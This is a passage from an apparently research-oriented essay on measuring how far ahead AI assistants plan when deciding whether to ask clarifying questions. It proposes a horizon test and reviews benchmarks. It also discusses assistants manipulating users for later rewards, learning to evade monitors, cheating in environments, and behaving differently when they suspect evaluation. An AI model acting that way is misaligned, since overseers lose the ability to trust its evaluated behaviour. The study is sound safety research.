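Myopia with approval does as well as a full horizon here because the overseer can easily forecast the benefit of the question. The approach looks best for a known set of lasting preferences, such as style, format and how often to check in. It suits open-ended work less well, since the overseer would have to recognize the value of every unusual question. Heath's results also suggest that an automated overseer may be hard to train.

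A horizon of one conversation is the simplest option and needs no forecasts. The assistant asks whenever the answer's benefit within the conversation outweighs the burden of asking. It loses 2 points in the table because it ignores later conversations. The assistant still has an incentive to influence people in ways that produce gains before the conversation ends.

One simple way for people to take over exploration is to have every new user fill in a form. The assistant then doesn't need a planning horizon longer than the current task, and people can review every question before anyone has to answer it. But with a fixed form, all users get the same questions, including users whose answers would change nothing, and preferences that change later are missed. A human mentor could adapt, but this would take much more time.

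Full-horizon training is the only one of these options that lets the assistant discover useful questions nobody foresaw. It also gives the assistant the strongest incentive to set up later rewards by harmful means, so its safety depends on the monitoring. Farquhar and colleagues warn against adding a monitor's verdict to the reward, because the agent may then learn to avoid detection rather than the harmful behavior. A designer who chooses a full horizon should therefore keep at least one monitor out of training and use what it finds to decide whether to deploy the assistant.

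## Testing which horizon a trained assistant acts on

An assistant may plan further ahead than its training horizon, like Carlsmith's gold-collecting model, or less far ahead if it never learned that asking questions helps. Settings changed after training also matter. When Ta and colleagues switched off the reasoning mode of two models, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked slightly fewer questions per dialogue (down from 1.07 to 0.96) and DeepSeek V4 Flash asked slightly more (up from 1.06 to 1.16). A designer therefore has to measure the horizon by varying how much work lies ahead and checking whether the assistant's behavior changes.

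### The Horizon Task

Psychologists already run such tests on people. *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) introduced the Horizon Task, in which a participant plays many short games with two slot machines whose average payouts are unknown. The experimenter dictates the first four plays of each game, either two on each machine or one on one machine and three on the other. The participant then gets either one free choice or six.

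The analysis focuses on the first free choice because, up to that point, the two kinds of game differ only in the number of choices left. What participants learn from that choice can improve five later choices in the six-choice game but none in the one-choice game. With six choices left, people picked the less familiar machine more often, which psychologists call directed exploration. Their choices were also noisier, which psychologists call random exploration.

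Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, found both effects again in data from 1,392 people. They also trained neural networks to predict the first free choice. The networks were right 81% of the time when one choice remained and 73% when six did, and the gap persisted however much information about each person they gave the networks. A longer horizon could similarly make an assistant's replies more varied, with a few more questions among them, without making it more willing to learn. A test of an assistant has to allow for this.

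The change in information seeking between horizons is more informative than its level at either one. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* (Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports results from 82 students who did the task and answered questions about choices such as $11 today or $30 in a week. Students who discounted delayed money more heavily showed a smaller rise in information seeking from one choice to six (a correlation of −0.30), as theory predicts. But with six choices left, they picked the less familiar machine about as often as everyone else. The correlation came from the games with one choice left, where they picked it more often than other students did, perhaps because they liked risk. Looking only at those games would have given the false impression that impatient people are more eager to learn.

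The effect can also be small. These students picked the less familiar machine in 51% of the games with one choice left and in 55% of those with six. The difference was not statistically significant.

### Bandit tests of language models

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave a language model a written version of the Horizon Task. *Exploring the Sensitivity of LLMs' Decision-Making Capabilities* (2023) repeated the experiment with different prompts and different amounts of randomness in the replies, and *CogBench* (2024) included the task in a larger set of psychology experiments. These studies are now dated, but *CogBench*'s scoring illustrates a problem for any such test. It counts any choice of the less familiar machine as directed exploration. A model that favored unfamiliar options regardless of horizon would make that choice at both horizons,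 so the games with one choice left have to serve as a baseline.

*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared three families of models with people on two bandit problems. One had two arms and lasted 10 rounds, and the other had four arms with drifting average rewards and lasted 300 rounds. Reasoning before each choice made the models explore in a more directed way. This brought them to about the human level in the two-armed problem, but they still explored less effectively than people in the drifting one. The models included o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which newer models have long since overtaken. Each problem had a fixed length, so the results don't show whether the models would have explored less with fewer rounds to go.

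Instructions also affect whether an assistant explores. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that models given only a general goal often settled early on a worse arm, and concluded that models don't recognize the need to explore unless told. If an assistant explores only when its prompt says to, its training horizon is a poor predictor of its behavior.

### Scoring a clarification policy

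RegretBench, a benchmark by Ta and colleagues, comes closer to an assistant's work. Each dialogue starts with an ambiguous request, such as a question about a film that shares its title with others. The model may ask up to five questions before it answers, and another language model plays the user. The model earns 1 point for a correct interpretation and loses points for length, questions that don't separate the possible meanings, questions asked after the meaning is clear, unhelpful replies from the user, and failing to answer within the limit.

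| Model | Correct interpretations | Questions per dialogue | Deduction for length | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| K2 Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | 4.58 | −4.24 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout understood the user equally often, but Scout scored a third less. It asked nearly twice as many questions, wrote nearly twice as much, and received more than six times the penalties. K2 Think V2 did far worse, mostly because of how much it wrote. It asked about twice as many questions as Scout, but its deduction for length was 21 times as large. Counting questions separately would help designers who use this scoring avoid mistaking a long-winded model for one that asks too much.

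Regret in this benchmark is the gap between a model's score and that of a reference planner, a program given the possible meanings and the questions that would distinguish them. Ta and colleagues also normalize regret by dividing it by the planner's gain over the best immediate answer, so 0 matches the planner and 1 is no better than answering at once. GPT-4.1's normalized regret was 0.58. Scout's was 0.97, so the benefit of its questions barely exceeded the penalty for asking them. In product searches, normalized regret ranged from 0.99 for the best of the three models tested to 2.01 for the worst.

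Prompts changed the policy slightly. Guidance on when to ask and when to answer raised Qwen 3.5 Flash's score from 0.566 to 0.586, with slightly fewer questions and about the same accuracy. One sample dialogue cut its questions from 1.07 to 0.95 per dialogue, but accuracy also fell, from 71.1% to 69.3%. The simulated user's behavior had a larger effect. When the user sometimes contradicted itself, the same model asked 2.33 questions and its accuracy was only 67.1%. A test of the planning horizon should therefore keep the system prompt and the simulated user fixed.

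### A test of the planning horizon

RegretBench can't show whether a model asks more questions when more work lies ahead, because each of its dialogues stands alone. The following test can, though it is a proposal based on the two-style example, not a published method.

1. Give the assistant an ambiguous writing task and the information that 70% of similar users want style A and 30% want style B. The user silently rewrites bad drafts, so the assistant can learn only by asking.
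2. Tell it how many tasks it will do for this user, counting the current one: 1, 3, 4, 20 or 100. Change nothing else in the wording.
3. Tell it whether it will remember the user's answers in later tasks, and make that true.
4. Vary the cost of a question. In one version, state the scoring outright. In another, convey the cost naturally, for example by saying that the user is in meetings and dislikes interruptions.
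5. Add a control in which the user accepts either style. The assistant should never ask about style here, so a rise in such questions at longer horizons is noise.
6. Run each condition many times in fresh conversations, with several phrasings of the task.
7. In some runs, let all the tasks happen, and record when the assistant asks and whether its later drafts use the answer.

With the scoring stated, an assistant that gives every task full weight should behave as follows.

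| Cost of the question | 1 task | 3 tasks | 4 tasks | 20 tasks | 100 tasks | Memory off, any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| 1 | Guess | Guess | Ask | Ask | Ask | Guess |
| 3 | Guess | Guess | Guess | Ask | Ask | Guess |
| 10 | Guess | Guess | Guess | Guess | Ask | Guess |

With a penalty of 1 for asking, the assistant should switch to asking between three and four tasks, and it should not switch at all with memory off. The natural version has no exact threshold because the assistant has to judge the penalty itself, but it should still ask more often as the number of tasks grows, and only with memory on. Both versions are necessary because a capable model can work out that 4 × 0.3 is more than 1 when someone sets it as a puzzle, and still ignore later tasks in ordinary work.

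The number of runs needed depends on how sharp the switch is. If the assistant asks in 20% of runs with three tasks and 80% with four, ten runs of each will probably show the difference. A designer needs nearly 400 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50%. The full grid has 40 conditions, so it makes sense to start with about 50 runs in each and add more around the switch.

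The cost at which an assistant stops asking also gives an estimate of its planning horizon. Suppose it expects 100 tasks and asks at a cost of 3 but not at 10. Since the answer gains 0.3 per task, the assistant is acting as if between 10 and 33 of those tasks counted. It might instead be misjudging the gain. Changing the odds to 50/50 raises the gain to 0.5 per task, so an assistant with the same horizon should stop asking at a cost between 5 and 17. If it stops outside that range, the horizon is probably not the whole explanation.

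### Recognizing the faults

The table shows what each fault does to the average score over twenty tasks, with memory on and a cost of 1.

| Behavior | How it shows | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asks once, at the start | Questions appear at four tasks and disappear with memory off | 19 |
| Never asks | No questions even with 100 tasks ahead | 14 |
| Asks regardless of horizon | Same rate at 1 task as at 100, and with memory off | 19 |
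| Asks late, before the eleventh task | First question comes after several drafts | 16 |
| Repeats the question every five tasks | Asks again although it has the answer | 16 |
| Asks only after the last draft | Answer can't affect any task | 13 |

An assistant that asks people what they want regardless of horizon gets full marks in long deployments, so a test with only long deployments would not reveal that it ignores the horizon. In a deployment with one task, the same assistant scores 0, while guessing would average 0.7.

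An assistant that guesses instead of asking may have a short horizon, or it may be one that would not ask whatever its horizon. At the lowest penalty for asking, 0.2, a question is worthwhile for the current task alone, so an assistant that still guesses has a problem that a longer horizon won't fix. If it asks at 0.2 but doesn't ask when the penalty is 1 and a hundred tasks lie ahead, a short horizon is the more likely explanation.

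If the assistant asks a question late, that suggests it isn't counting the earlier tasks it did without the answer. Asking late would be reasonable if a later task mattered much more, so the test makes all the tasks equally important.

An assistant may repeat a question because of poor memory or out of habit. The tester can find out which by putting the user's answer in the latest message. If the assistant stops asking, it was failing to retrieve the answer. If it keeps asking, it is probably doing so out of habit, as some assistants do when they end every reply with an offer or a question. The same habit could lead it to ask, after the last draft, whether to keep the style for next time, even though no more drafts are planned.

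### When the assistant doubts the test

An assistant may not believe the number of tasks it is told. Suppose it thinks there is a probability *q* that the promised tasks will happen, and otherwise expects only the current one. With N tasks promised, it should ask at a cost of 1 when

$$0.3\,[1 + q(N-1)] > 1.$$

A perfectly patient assistant that has been promised four tasks should ask only if *q* is above 0.78. The threshold falls to 0.12 with 20 tasks and 0.024 with 100. Mild doubt about the promise can therefore keep such an assistant guessing at four tasks, when it would otherwise have switched to asking, but it can't explain why an assistant still guesses when promised 100. Actually running the promised tasks should reduce this doubt, because an assistant that has already done ten tasks for a user has better reason to expect an eleventh.

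Recent models also often recognize that they are in an evaluation, and sometimes say so, but this doesn't necessarily invalidate the test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety evaluations and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was testing had a large effect, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong.

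*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post by peralice (2026), reports a result that may be compatible with this one, though it seems to contradict it. Adding one line that said the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating in that environment from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The results may be compatible because the line also hinted at what was being measured. peralice describes the findings, which came from a couple of days' work, as very tentative.

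For a horizon test, the greater danger is probably that the assistant guesses the test is about clarifying questions. It might then ask more at every horizon because it thinks asking is the right answer. If the rate of asking rises by the same amount in every condition, the difference between horizons remains, as it does in the Horizon Task. But if the rate rises to nearly 100% in every condition, there is no difference left to measure. The assistant is most likely to guess the purpose in the version with stated scoring, because the scoring makes it almost obvious. It is less likely to guess in the natural version, especially if the ambiguous request comes in the middle of other work.

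An assistant can suspect a test without writing that down, so discarding the runs in which it mentions a test does not reliably remove the runs in which it suspects one. Monitors commonly read a model's written reasoning, and *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening.

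More realistic test material should help. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes starting from real conversations in a recent deployment, which give a new model less reason to suspect a test, and removing identifying details. A designer could replay the same conversations with memory on and off and compare how often the assistant asks about lasting preferences. Comparing long-standing users with new ones would be less informative, because the two groups probably ask for different things and the assistant may already know what long-standing users want.
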